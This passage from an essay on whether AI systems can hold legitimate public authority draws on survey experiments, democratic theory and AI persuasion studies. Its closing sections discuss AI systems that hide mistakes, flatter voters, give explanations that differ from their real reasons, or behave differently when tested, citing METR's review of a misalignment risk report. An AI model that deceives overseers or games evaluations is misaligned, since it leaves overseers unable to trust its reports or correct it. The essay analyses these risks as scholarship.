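Respondents gave AI alone the lowest ratings. On five-point scales, they rated its process about 0.35 points below the politicians' for being fair, satisfactory and appropriate. They also accepted its budget less, by about the same amount, although the budgets were identical. When politicians passed the AI's proposal, neither rating differed significantly from the ratings for politicians alone. The effects were small (equivalent to correlations of about 0.15), and the respondents were unpaid volunteers, 59% of whom had higher education.

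Approval by an elected politician seems to have reassured people that the process was fair, but not that they had a say in it. Respondents thought that people like them had less influence when AI proposed the budget and politicians approved it than when politicians worked without AI, and less still when AI decided alone. Their sense of influence was low in every case, at only 1.9 out of 5 even when politicians worked without AI.

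Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, studied decisions closer to those of a benefits office. They had 294 people in the US each rate 30 short descriptions of government decisions made by software, and 305 others rate decisions made by humans. The decisions ranged from which potholes to fix to who gets parole, with error rates between 10% and 50%. Respondents rated their agreement that each decision was legitimate on a slider from −100 to +100.

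| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Software, with a professional hired to oversee the decision | 8.94 |
| Software, with citizens notified that a program decides | −3.86 |
| People | −8.72 |
| Software, with neither oversight nor notification | −26.39 |

Software with an overseer even did better than people deciding alone, but the comparison is uneven because the descriptions of human decisions mentioned no overseer.

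With other factors held constant, hiring a professional overseer raised the approval rating by 11 points compared with notification alone, even though respondents knew nothing else about the professional. Raising the software's error rate by ten percentage points, or one more wrong decision in every ten decisions, lowered the rating by about the same amount.

Notifying people also helped compared with doing nothing. It may help less in business, since *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) found that notices and impact statements generally did not make companies' algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate.

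### Hearings, reasons and brief reviews

A claimant might care more about getting a chance to speak and understanding the result than about who decides. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, which reports two experiments with 1,710 and 5,086 Americans. In the first experiment's scenarios, a man called John lost a dispute over a $2,500 camera, was denied bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail case. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could follow how the decision was made.

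In the larger experiment, having an algorithm decide lowered the fairness rating by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale. A hearing raised it by 0.29 and an understandable decision by 0.30, so an algorithm that offered both would seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. A human judge who offered both would still seem fairer than the algorithm, because these improvements raised the ratings of humans and algorithms by about the same amount.

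In his hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The researchers found no significant difference between the benefit of that hearing and the benefit of a hearing before a judge.

They also asked people how accurate and thorough they thought the decision-maker was. Lower expectations of accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap between human and machine, and doubts that the algorithm had considered all the relevant facts accounted for another 27%. The feeling that John had less of a voice accounted for only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that nobody can check, but if the estimates are roughly right, an agency could narrow the gap by convincing people that its software is accurate. That may be hard, since people expected the algorithm to be less accurate even though the descriptions had called both it and the judge highly accurate.

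Giving reasons seems to help outside the courts too, as Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, found for public decision-making.

Another way to close the gap is to give a human the final say. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this with 7,651 participants, who judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Overall, the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, which describes an earlier presentation of the research, some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one, and the brief review was enough to close the gap.

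The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a seriously flawed process look legitimate. At the benefit agency, an official with 72 seconds per claim might therefore satisfy the public as much as one with 12 minutes.

### How much weight people want AI to have

Haesevoets and colleagues (2024), in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, ran three studies in the UK. People wanted AI to have some weight in decisions, but considerably less than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise these groups instead of deciding by itself. They thought AI, like human experts, contributed more to good results than to public participation or a fair process.

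Some surveys have found much more enthusiasm. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain found that 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI. Lechterman reports in *The Perfect Politician* that support was above 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in the UK. Two years earlier, 25% of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country, according to a survey that Starke and Lünich cite.

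The two surveys asked different questions, though Europeans may also have become more favorable to AI in the two years between them. People asked about replacing politicians may compare AI with politicians they dislike. They could also want AI to replace a few members of parliament and still expect the rest to control it. The 51% figure is therefore weak evidence that people would accept a benefits system with no human involvement.

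### When naming a human lowers acceptance

Most of this research comes from democracies, but *Power in the Loop* (2026) examines China's Covid health code, which combined an algorithm's assessment of each person's infection risk with intervention by officials. Respondents considered cases in which the system ordered them into quarantine even though they were confident they posed no risk. They were less likely to call the decision reasonable if officials had taken part than if a big-data model had decided alone.

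Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration were especially likely to see full automation as more legitimate. Communist Party members were more likely to favour human involvement. According to the study, this is because disadvantaged groups expect officials to discriminate against them, while Party members expect to benefit from officials' discretion. This fits the argument that software can free people from officials' arbitrary decisions, though people may be wrong to believe that software is impartial.

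Authoritarian government may not be the whole explanation. These respondents were judging decisions they believed were wrong, and an official who lets an obvious mistake through may seem worse than a program that makes one. Waldman and Martin's American respondents also judged human errors more harshly, with each ten-point rise in the error rate lowering approval by about 15 points for human decision-makers, compared with 11 for software. But an overseer still raised the software's ratings in that study, so errors alone probably don't explain the Chinese result either.

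### What acceptance depends on

The evidence is mixed on whether human involvement matters more when the stakes are higher. In Waldman and Martin's study, software got its lowest ratings for decisions about parole and health services, and adding a human overseer raised ratings most for parole, policing and health. With an overseer, ratings no longer differed significantly by type of decision. However, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that the gap between human and machine was not significantly larger for a manslaughter sentence than for a camera refund.

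Public acceptance may depend on how much political disagreement a decision involves, as well as on its stakes. Haesevoets and colleagues found that people thought AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. Benefit claimants might accept software that checks their income against a limit but object to software that sets the limit, even though both affect whether they can pay the rent.

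Trust in the officials involved also seems to matter. In *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, 20 people interviewed in Norway were generally positive about government AI, partly because they trusted the government and partly because humans remained in the loop. The Chinese result held after the researchers accounted for trust in local and central government, but people may trust a government in general and still expect the official who handles their case to treat them badly. *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens’ Expectations of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, based on experiments with a Norwegian panel, found that people sometimes want officials to be more like them when those officials use AI. An agency may gain little acceptance by adding officials whom claimants distrust.

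People also care about getting the outcome they want. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money and owed 30% of it as a tax that went to charitable causes. They could pay to influence which causes received the tax instead of leaving the choice to chance. When they had more influence, they paid more for it and evaded less tax. But most also correctly expected that they would find the other participants' choices acceptable. Engel concludes that participants valued having a say largely as a way to get the money where they wanted it.

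Outcomes don't fully explain approval, because Starke and Lünich's respondents judged the same budget differently depending on who made it. But outcomes do make average approval hard to interpret. The benefit agency pays 70,000 claims a year and refuses 30,000. If 90% of the people it pays and 30% of those it refuses call the system legitimate, overall approval is 72%. Even if all 2,000 hostel residents rejected the system, overall approval would fall by at most two percentage points. A survey of people who have never claimed benefits, like most of these experiments, would be even less informative about how claimants feel.

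Finally, acceptance might depend on what people know about the human's role. Waldman and Martin's respondents couldn't tell whether the professional could overrule the software, and may have imagined someone who checks each decision carefully. But imagining a careful check can't fully explain the 2026 experiments, in which people were still satisfied after reading that the review was brief. Perhaps they assumed that an experienced judge can spot a bad recommendation quickly, though there is little support for this in the evidence on sign-off.

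### What acceptance can prove

In the agency's trial, having officials sign off each claim raised the number of wrong decisions from 5,000 to 5,400. If Waldman and Martin's results applied here, the officials' presence would raise the system's public approval rating by about 11 points and the extra errors would lower it by less than half a point, so approval would rise even though the system had become slightly less accurate. This is only a rough guide, because their study didn't test error rates below 10%.

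Public acceptance therefore can't set the minimum amount of human involvement. If it did, the agency could meet the standard with the cheapest reviewer people would tolerate, even if that reviewer had no effect on the decisions. The agency might also do too little for people who distrust officials. A claimant who prefers software because officials have treated her badly still needs someone to correct the software's mistakes, and she has good reason to want better officials.

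Public acceptance would be better evidence of legitimacy if people knew how the oversight worked. An agency that uses software to assess claims could tell claimants how many errors its officials correct, how many they introduce and how long they spend on each claim. It could then ask whether claimants want officials to sign off on decisions or would prefer the same staff to phone people whose claims the software has refused. Their answers still wouldn't settle whether the agency is entitled to decide.

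Rejection can also be informative. If hostel residents consider the system much less legitimate than other claimants do, the agency has a reason to audit the residents' claims separately, though the residents could be mistaken about how the software treats them.

An agency can't ignore public rejection, even when its decisions are sound. Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht point out that governments need people to see their decisions as legitimate because coercion is costly and inefficient. The benefit agency depends on claimants to report changes in their income and send payslips. If they stop cooperating because they think the system is rigged, the software will have worse information and make more mistakes. In 2020, the UK used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled. Students protested, and the government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days.

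The de Fine Lichts think that giving people justifications for decisions could be enough to make the decisions seem legitimate, even without full disclosure of how the system works. Engel adds that people's willingness to follow legal rules depends most on how officials or courts have treated them or someone close to them. Both points suggest that the agency would do better to write clear refusal letters and answer objections properly than to advertise that a human approves every claim. If it advertised human approval and a newspaper then reported that officials spend 72 seconds on each case, it could quickly lose the public's trust and take years to regain it.

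## Whether elections show that a little participation is enough

Most citizens take very little part in government. Suppose a country votes every four years and its benefit agency decides 400,000 claims between elections. A typical voter would know nothing about any of those claims, but most people would still think the elected government is entitled to run the agency. If one vote every four years can give a government that right, perhaps an equally infrequent vote could give it to an AI system.

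Theorists of minimal democracy seem to offer the best support for the idea that a little participation is enough. They hold that democracy consists of competitive elections that can remove rulers, and that it requires little of citizens beyond voting.

### Competing for votes

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that voters choose who will decide, rather than deciding what they want and then electing representatives to carry it out. On his definition, a country is democratic if people gain political power through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote".

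Schumpeter had a low opinion of voters. He wrote that a typical citizen puts less effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. Bridge players quickly learn when they have made a mistake, but someone who votes for a bad tariff may never find out. Politicians and interest groups can therefore use advertising methods to create much of what passes for the will of the people. Smokers eventually notice that a well-advertised cigarette is bad, but nobody can try out a national policy as easily.

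Schumpeter still insisted on competition. He says a country isn't democratic if a monarch appoints and dismisses the ministers and there is no way to compete for the monarch's power, even if the monarch is so popular that voters reject every proposal to change the arrangement. By the same reasoning, an AI system with 90% approval in the polls wouldn't be democratic if nobody could stand against it.

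Competition also gives politicians a reason to look for demands that others have neglected. Schumpeter's examples include unemployed people's wish for unemployment benefit. He thought such a wish could lie dormant for decades until a politician put it in a programme.

But Schumpeter was describing a method of choosing governments, not explaining why the winners have a moral right to rule. Anyone who wants to show that elections make rulers legitimate needs a further argument.

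### Getting rid of rulers

The political scientist William Riker expected even less from elections. As the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* explains, he thought that nobody can learn from votes what the people want. Suppose voters form three equal groups, which rank three ways of deciding benefit claims as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
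|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strict software | Lenient software | Officials |
| B | Lenient software | Officials | Strict software |
| C | Officials | Strict software | Lenient software |

Two-thirds of voters prefer strict software to lenient software, two-thirds prefer lenient software to officials, and two-thirds prefer officials to strict software. Whichever option the country adopts, two-thirds of voters would prefer a different one.

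Riker concluded that voting is just "a way to get rid of rulers". Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021) gives a fuller version, in which voters hold "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto" that can still help prevent tyranny.

Mackie (2003), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, objects that this amounts to removing officials at random. If votes carried no information about what people wanted, a minister who halved the agency's errors would be as likely to lose office as one who doubled them, and neither would have a reason to do better. This objection seems right against Riker's more extreme claims. But voters' preferences don't always form a cycle like the one in the table, and voters can agree that a government has failed without agreeing on what should replace it.

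### Taking turns

The political scientist Adam Przeworski thinks changing governments would be worthwhile even if chance decided when. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), he imagines a country that tosses a coin at the end of each term to decide whether the government stays. The government can't improve its chances by behaving well, but the losing side has a reason not to start a civil war, because it may win the next toss.

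Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two parties holds office each term. A term in office is worth 70 to a party, a term in opposition is worth 30, and each future term counts for 10% less than the one before. A party that has just lost the toss can expect a total of 480 if it waits for later tosses. If rebelling is worth 400, allowing for the cost of fighting and the chance of defeat, the party will wait. But if the winners never toss the coin again, the losers can expect only 300 and would do better to rebel. A permanent AI government would give its opponents the same reason to fight, even if a majority had voted for it.

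Przeworski considers whether the two sides could instead sign a contract that gave one of them permanent power and guaranteed the other a fixed share of the benefits. He thinks this would fail because no contract can cover everything that might happen. The permanent ruler would decide whatever the contract left open, and could use that power to weaken the other side until it could no longer enforce the contract.

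Real countries vote instead of tossing coins, and votes also show each side how many people might resist if it cheated. Przeworski doubts that taking part in a vote creates a duty to respect the result. He defends elections mainly because they let people settle conflicts without killing each other.

Even this minimal kind of democracy, which requires little of each citizen, depends heavily on the country's institutions. Przeworski (2024) says in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* that a regime is democratic only if people are free to choose and remove governments. For that they need civil and political rights, neutral election officials and the rule of law.

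None of these three writers shows that an election gives the winners a moral right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt offer an argument that might. They say that people who live together can't avoid some limits on their freedom, but can object when some of them make the decisions and the rest have to obey. Giving everyone equal influence over collective decisions answers that objection. On this view, equal votes and the power to remove rulers both matter.

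### Why elections favour people who seem superior

Equal votes don't give everyone an equal chance of holding office. In *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997), the political theorist Bernard Manin points out that ancient Athens filled most offices by lottery, and that Greek writers associated elections with oligarchy. Voters need some reason to prefer one candidate to another, so they tend to pick someone who stands out in a quality they value, such as eloquence or expertise. People who are famous or can pay for a campaign also have a head start. Elections are therefore a form of elite selection, in which voters choose a small group they think is better able to govern, and that group decides for everyone.

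In Manin's account, voters give power to people who seem superior to them, by a standard the voters choose. Giving power to software because it outperforms officials is therefore a larger step than it may seem, since voters may not have chosen the measure of performance. The agency's software would score better on accuracy with the low cut-off, but voters who cared more about wrongful refusals might prefer the high one.

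Manin thinks elections are democratic as well as aristocratic, because all citizens have an equal say in which qualities matter and in dismissing representatives who disappoint them. Engineers who choose an AI system by its test scores have decided for everyone else which qualities matter.

### The attack on thin democracy

The political theorist Benjamin Barber thought electing superior people was a poor substitute for self-government. In *Strong Democracy* (1984), he called liberal democracy "thin" because it treats politics as a way to protect private interests and asks little of citizens except voting. He compared voting to using a public toilet, where people queue, shut themselves in a small compartment, relieve themselves of their burden and go home. He wanted neighbourhood assemblies, more referendums and some offices filled by lottery, so that everyone would govern at least some of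 the time.

Barber thought that people form their political judgement by taking part. Someone who has to argue about benefit rules with a neighbour who lives on benefits may change their mind about how bad a wrongful refusal is. Ingham (2016) mentions in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy* that other participatory democrats, such as Carole Pateman, make a similar reply to Schumpeter. If participation educates people, their ignorance may partly result from having so few chances to take part.

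Deliberative democrats care more about the exchange of reasons before a vote. They think the losers have more reason to accept a result if the winners had to justify their position and listen to objections. Przeworski replies that people often still disagree when they have run out of arguments, and that the count of votes, not the discussion, then authorises the government to coerce the losers. He also thinks participatory reforms do little about the basic problem that everyone has to live under some laws they dislike.

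Przeworski is right that discussion can't replace voting, but it can change how people vote, especially on a subject most of them have never considered. Few voters will have a view about a benefit system's cut-off until somebody explains that the more accurate setting refuses twice as many eligible people.

### The parity argument

An argument for ruling by AI with only occasional public approval might run as follows:

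1. Citizens occasionally choose between competing elites and take almost no part in the decisions that follow, and this is enough to make their rulers legitimate.
2. Approving an AI system would take no less participation than that.
3. So approval of this kind would make the AI system legitimate.

The second premise is easy to satisfy, because voting on a benefits system takes as long as voting for a parliament. But that premise concerns only the amount of participation, while the first depends on what participation can achieve. A ballot paper with one name takes as long to fill in as one with five, but it gives voters no choice between candidates.

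Ingham's work suggests a better version of the argument by explaining how people who do very little can still have control. He imagines an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank but knows nothing about monetary policy and has no opinion on it. The autocrat still controls monetary policy, because if he formed an opinion, the banker would follow it to keep the job. Ingham compares him to a rider who lets the horse go where it likes. Apathetic citizens can control policy in the same way, as long as the policy would change if they came to want something else.

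A little participation may be enough if the system would actually change when people tried to change it. For an AI system, that depends on whether voters can choose between rival systems, vote again later, have a real chance of removing the system and can get information from someone other than its operators. Their votes should also count equally, since otherwise only some people would have control.

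### Four ways to approve an AI system

The four arrangements in the table would all involve some approval by people, but they do very differently on these points.

| Arrangement | Rivals | Repetition | Real chance of removal | Independent information | Equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One referendum on one system | Only the status quo | None | Only if the law provides for it | Little | Yes, once |
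| Rival parties offer different systems | Yes, unless they share a supplier | Every election | Yes, if the agency can switch | Yes, from the opposition | Yes |
| Elected officials adopt a system and can withdraw it | Rival parties, but perhaps not rival systems | Every election | Yes, indirectly | Depends on audits and the press | Yes |
| An appointed board signs | None | The board signs often but the public never votes | Only through whoever appoints the board | Usually little | No |

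Suppose 60% of voters approve a system that decides all benefit claims, and the law doesn't provide for another vote. If 2% of voters leave the electorate each year and are replaced by new ones, after 20 years about a third of the electorate will never have voted on the system. By then, the software may also have little in common with what voters approved. A referendum question can't settle every future update, so whoever controls the updates has the kind of leftover power that makes Przeworski's contract fail.

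Repeating the referendum every four years would help only if the agency could manage without the system. If the agency has kept too few officials to decide claims by hand, removing the system would leave most claimants waiting, so some voters who would otherwise remove it will sensibly vote to keep it.

Rival parties would do better, because one could offer the low cut-off and another the high one, and voters could choose between them and switch at the next election. The losing party would also have a reason to look for and publicise the winning system's mistakes, provided it could see the audit data.

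People vote on taxes, schools and wars at the same time, so a party might win in spite of its benefits software. The parties might also license the same model from the same company, so voters could change the cut-off but not the supplier. If three parties each offered a different system, two-thirds of voters could prefer one of the losing systems to the winner, as in Riker's cycle.

A minister would more likely adopt the system and promise to withdraw it if it went wrong. Voters would never approve the software themselves, just as Ingham's autocrat never chose an interest rate. If enough voters objected, the minister would have to act or risk losing office. This works only if the minister has another way to decide claims and an independent auditor publishes the system's mistakes.

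This arrangement is weakest at protecting small groups. The 4,000 people whom the agency wrongly refuses each year are 0.04% of an electorate of ten million, probably too few to worry a minister. A politician might take up their cause, as Schumpeter describes, but they could wait a long time for one, so they need appeals and courts as well as votes.

Subject to that, a minister's approval could well make the system legitimate, but it wouldn't show that the parity argument is sound, because the elected government already had authority over the agency and used it to adopt the software. Voters approved a government they can remove, so the system's legitimacy doesn't depend on treating the AI as elected too.

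The public can't choose or dismiss the members of an appointed board, even though a board that signed a monthly report on the system would approve it 48 times in four years, far more often than any voter. Judged only by the amount of participation, this would be the best of the four arrangements. If the system's operator appoints the members and writes their briefing papers, the operator is close to approving its own system. A board that an elected minister can dismiss has a better claim to legitimacy, though that claim still depends on the minister paying attention.

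Consulting ordinary citizens wouldn't fix this unless they had some power. OpenAI, for example, has funded experiments with what it called a democratic process for deciding how AI should behave, but said the experiments weren't intended to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* points out that the public hasn't delegated anything to a citizen panel of this kind. The panel doesn't report back to the public, and it may disband before most people hear what it decided. It can tell a company what a cross-section of people think, but the company is free to ignore it.

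### Whether elections are too little

Someone might accept the comparison between elections and approving AI but draw the opposite conclusion. If it seems wrong for people to have so little say over an AI system, perhaps they also have too little say over their governments, a view Barber would presumably share.

But besides voting, citizens can join parties, protest, strike, talk to journalists and take the government to court. A government that held honest elections but banned all this between them would have a much weaker claim to rule, and its elections wouldn't stay honest for long. Even Schumpeter, who thought it against the spirit of democracy for public anger to force a government into a particular policy, expected free competition for office to bring a good deal of free discussion and a fairly free press.

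This makes elections look like more than minimal participation, though it may not satisfy Barber, since many people never do any of these things. But even if an occasional vote is too little to make a government legitimate, that doesn't help the case for AI, because it would also be too little to make an AI system legitimate.

It could also be reasonable to accept an imperfect parliament but refuse an AI system on the same terms. Voters have often removed parliaments and know roughly what happens next, but they have no experience of removing an AI government.

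### Choosing rulers for their ability

A case for rule by AI could also rely on ability instead of approval. Plato thought that people with the right knowledge and character should rule, an idea the political scientist Robert Dahl calls guardianship in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). An AI system that beat officials in every test would be an obvious candidate for guardian. Estlund objected that knowing better doesn't make anyone boss. Dahl also doubts that would-be guardians know better in the way they need to.

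Dahl argues that governing well requires moral judgement and good intentions as well as technical knowledge. Experts on nuclear weapons know more than other people about missiles, but this doesn't qualify them to decide what risks a country should take with millions of lives. Similarly, a test can show how many wrongful refusals the agency's software makes at each cut-off, but not how many wrongful payments it would be worth making to avoid one wrongful refusal.

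Dahl accepts that people often need to leave decisions to experts. A patient can follow a doctor's advice and still decide whether to have the operation, or find another doctor. Under guardianship, people would give up the final say altogether. Dahl also asks how a society would identify good guardians and what it would do if they turned out badly.

Testing addresses part of that worry for AI, because developers can try software on thousands of cases before giving it any power, which nobody could do with Plato's philosophers. But a test covers only the situations its designers thought of. A system's good record while officials can switch it off is also weak evidence of how it would perform if they couldn't, partly because the officials would have corrected some of its mistakes.

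The philosopher Jason Brennan (not the Brennan who wrote about Australia's disability scheme) defends "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that people have a right not to live under the decisions of incompetent voters, just as a defendant has a right not to lose their freedom because of a jury that ignored the evidence. His possible remedies include extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge and a council of knowledgeable citizens that could veto laws.

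Another of his proposals, "government by simulated oracle", is closer to rule by software. People would state their political preferences, take a quiz and give demographic information. Statisticians would then estimate what the public would want if it were well informed, and the government would do that.

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) describes a project that used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train language models to predict an individual's political preferences, so that a model could take that person's place in a collective decision. Lazar and Manuali think language models should be kept well out of formal democratic decisions. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, and that people with conflicting interests need a fair and open procedure for resolving their conflicts. They would rather use the models to help people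 find information and hold their leaders to account.

Brennan's jury example shows that good intentions and equal votes don't excuse incompetence. That is a reason to make decision-makers competent, but people also need a way to remove competent rulers. Most of his proposals keep competing parties and regular elections, so even if he is right, they don't support a permanent AI government.

Another problem with testing voters is that well-off and well-educated people would probably do better. Brennan replies that badly informed voters often don't know which policies would help them, so their votes do little to protect them. He may be right about trade policy. But the agency's software gets a quarter of the hostel residents' claims wrong, and those residents know something important about the software that a quiz on the constitution wouldn't test.

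### When the system can shape opinion

If people can vote out an AI system, the system or its owners would benefit from persuading them to keep it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

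Most researchers who study AI persuasion pay people to discuss a particular topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited registered voters in three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to a new assistant. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

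The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. (On a broader scale of three questions, the hidden persuasion had a small but statistically significant effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.)

The hidden persuasion seems to have had so little effect mainly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% still hadn't seen a mention by the end. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

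This is good news about general-purpose assistants, but the situation is different for an assistant that runs a public service, because a claimant who asks the agency's chatbot why it refused a claim has already raised the subject. The study also has some evidence about such conversations. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, and instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinions about five times as far as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion about basic income, and a smaller effect remained three weeks later.

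A small effect can decide a close vote. If 49.6% of voters would otherwise support keeping a system, a shift of one point would save it. Advertising can have an effect that large too, and people don't usually say that it makes elections worthless. Approval can count even if it has been influenced, but there must be some amount of influence at which it stops counting.

Suppose Ingham's autocrat has an adviser who can convince him of anything about a policy's likely effects. The autocrat still controls the policy, which is why the adviser takes the trouble to mislead him. But if the adviser could make him want any policy at all, the adviser would be the real ruler. Ingham doesn't expect any group to have that much power over voters where politics is genuinely competitive. If a conservative party suddenly backed a huge expansion of welfare, for example, many of its supporters would stop treating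 its positions as a guide to conservative policy.

Voters can notice a change like that because they have other sources of information. They would find it much harder to judge a benefits system if most of what they knew about it came from the system itself. Its chatbot could mislead them with a true statement, such as that 95% of decisions are correct, by leaving out the hostel residents. To make voters' approval meaningful, an agency could stop its chatbot from discussing whether they should keep the system, and have an outside auditor publish the error rates for each group well before the vote.

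Voters can also lose control of a system without anyone misleading them. Przeworski warns that people who are getting what they want may support a government even while it removes the means of voting it out. Ordinary budget cuts could make a good AI system similarly hard to remove. Voters might approve it at every election for 20 years, then decide to replace it and find that nobody knew how to do its work.

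## How authority given to an AI differs from an elected representative's

When a minister adopts software to decide benefit claims, the software's authority is delegated. The minister already holds the power, lends it to the software within limits and can take it back. An elected representative has representative authority, because people chose the representative to decide on their behalf and can hold the representative to account. If an AI could also have representative authority, it wouldn't need a minister above it, and voters could perhaps give it the minister's job.

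### Whether an AI could be a representative

Most discussions of representation start from *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who thought people use the word for several different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she distinguished how representatives get their position (authorisation) and answer for what they do (accountability) from whether they resemble the people they represent, symbolise them, or act in their interests.

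Authorisation is probably the easiest of these for an AI, since a country could simply put one on the ballot. A chatbot called Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built one called SAM with a similar aim. Lechterman, who surveys proposals for automated politicians, reports that no such candidate had won an election. If one did, it would be hard to say what the voters had authorised. A politician who breaks a promise is still the person voters elected, but if a supplier updated an elected AI every month, it would change 48 times in a four-year term, and voters would have chosen only the original version. A law could prohibit changes to that version until the next election, but then the supplier couldn't fix its faults.

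An AI is harder to hold accountable than an elected politician. Voters could remove an elected AI as easily as a politician, but as far as anyone knows, losing office wouldn't hurt it. Removal would get rid of a bad representative without giving the next one a reason to behave. Developers could train the AI to want re-election, but it would then share a politician's reasons to flatter voters and hide mistakes. Voters might do better to punish the company that developed the AI, for example by electing a government that cancels its contract. The company would then answer for the decisions, although nobody elected it.

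An AI can reflect people's opinions without sharing their experiences. A model trained on surveys might predict hostel residents' opinions better than a member of parliament (MP) who has never met one, but it has never shared an address with strangers or waited for a benefit payment. Many MPs haven't either, but voters can elect some who have, and they may notice problems that no survey asked about. This difference in experience seems smaller than the difference in accountability, since few people think an MP who grew up rich has no right to vote on benefits.

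Symbolic standing depends on whether people accept the representative as standing for them. An AI could have it, as a flag or a constitutional monarch does. But these symbols have little or no power to make decisions, so this kind of acceptance is a poor reason to give anyone power over benefit claims.

The strongest argument for giving an AI authority is that it could serve people's interests well. The benefit agency's software already makes fewer mistakes than its officials, and a more capable system might also write better rules. But someone still has to define people's interests. Some theorists define them as what people say they want and others as what would be good for them, and an AI could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

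Lechterman adds that representatives negotiate compromises, manage staff, sit on committees and meet the people a law would affect, and thinks a chatbot couldn't do all this without supervision. That objection gets weaker as AI agents improve. But being able to do the whole job wouldn't give an AI the right to do it, just as being good at investing doesn't give someone the right to take over a friend's accounts.

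### Trusting a representative's character

AI's supporters could use the work of the political scientist Jane Mansbridge to get around the problem of punishment. Many theories of representation assume that representatives and voters want different things, so voters must watch their representatives, reward the good ones and punish the bad ones. Mansbridge calls this the sanctions model and thinks it often doesn't work. In her selection model, voters look for someone who already wants what they want, so they need to watch that person less. Parents do something similar when, instead of installing cameras, they look for a babysitter who likes children.

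If voters do well to select politicians who will act well without the threat of punishment, this approach might work even better for an AI. Developers can give an AI the same dilemma repeatedly with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a candidate. The AI also has no donors to repay and no relatives looking for contracts. Voters can't punish it, but that may not matter, because a good representative selected this way doesn't need the threat.

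Mansbridge keeps accountability but returns to an older meaning, in which representatives explain what they did and why. In the best version, voters and representatives question each other to see whether they still agree. An AI could be very good at this. An MP who represents 100,000 people and spends 1,000 hours a year talking to them has 36 seconds a year for each, while an AI could talk to all of them for as long as they liked. But its explanations would have to give the real reasons for its decisions, and an AI can produce plausible explanations that don't match those reasons.

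On the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld's account, an AI could represent people who had never given it a right to decide for them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the account, someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. If a parliament let an AI speak and vote as the member for a district, the AI would be that district's representative by this test. Similarly, a dictator's ambassador represents the country at an international meeting because the other delegations accept the ambassador, even if nobody at home had any say. The test doesn't address who ought to be a representative.

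The selection model is therefore the better argument, but it depends on knowing what the AI is disposed to do. In October 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims that their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

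In Mansbridge's selection model, voters trust a representative who could do harm because they know the representative doesn't want to. METR's reassurance had nearly the opposite basis. It came largely from the models being unable to do enough harm, and it shrinks as the models improve. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, which is all that voters would have had. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

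Voters learn less about a candidate's character from tests if the candidate behaves differently when tested. Suppose 5% of AI systems would abuse power if nobody were watching, and every good system passes the tests. If the tests catch 80% of the bad systems, about 1% of those that pass are bad. But if bad systems can usually tell that they are being tested, and the tests catch only 20% of them, about 4% of those that pass are bad. That is close to the original 5%, so voters would learn almost nothing from the tests.

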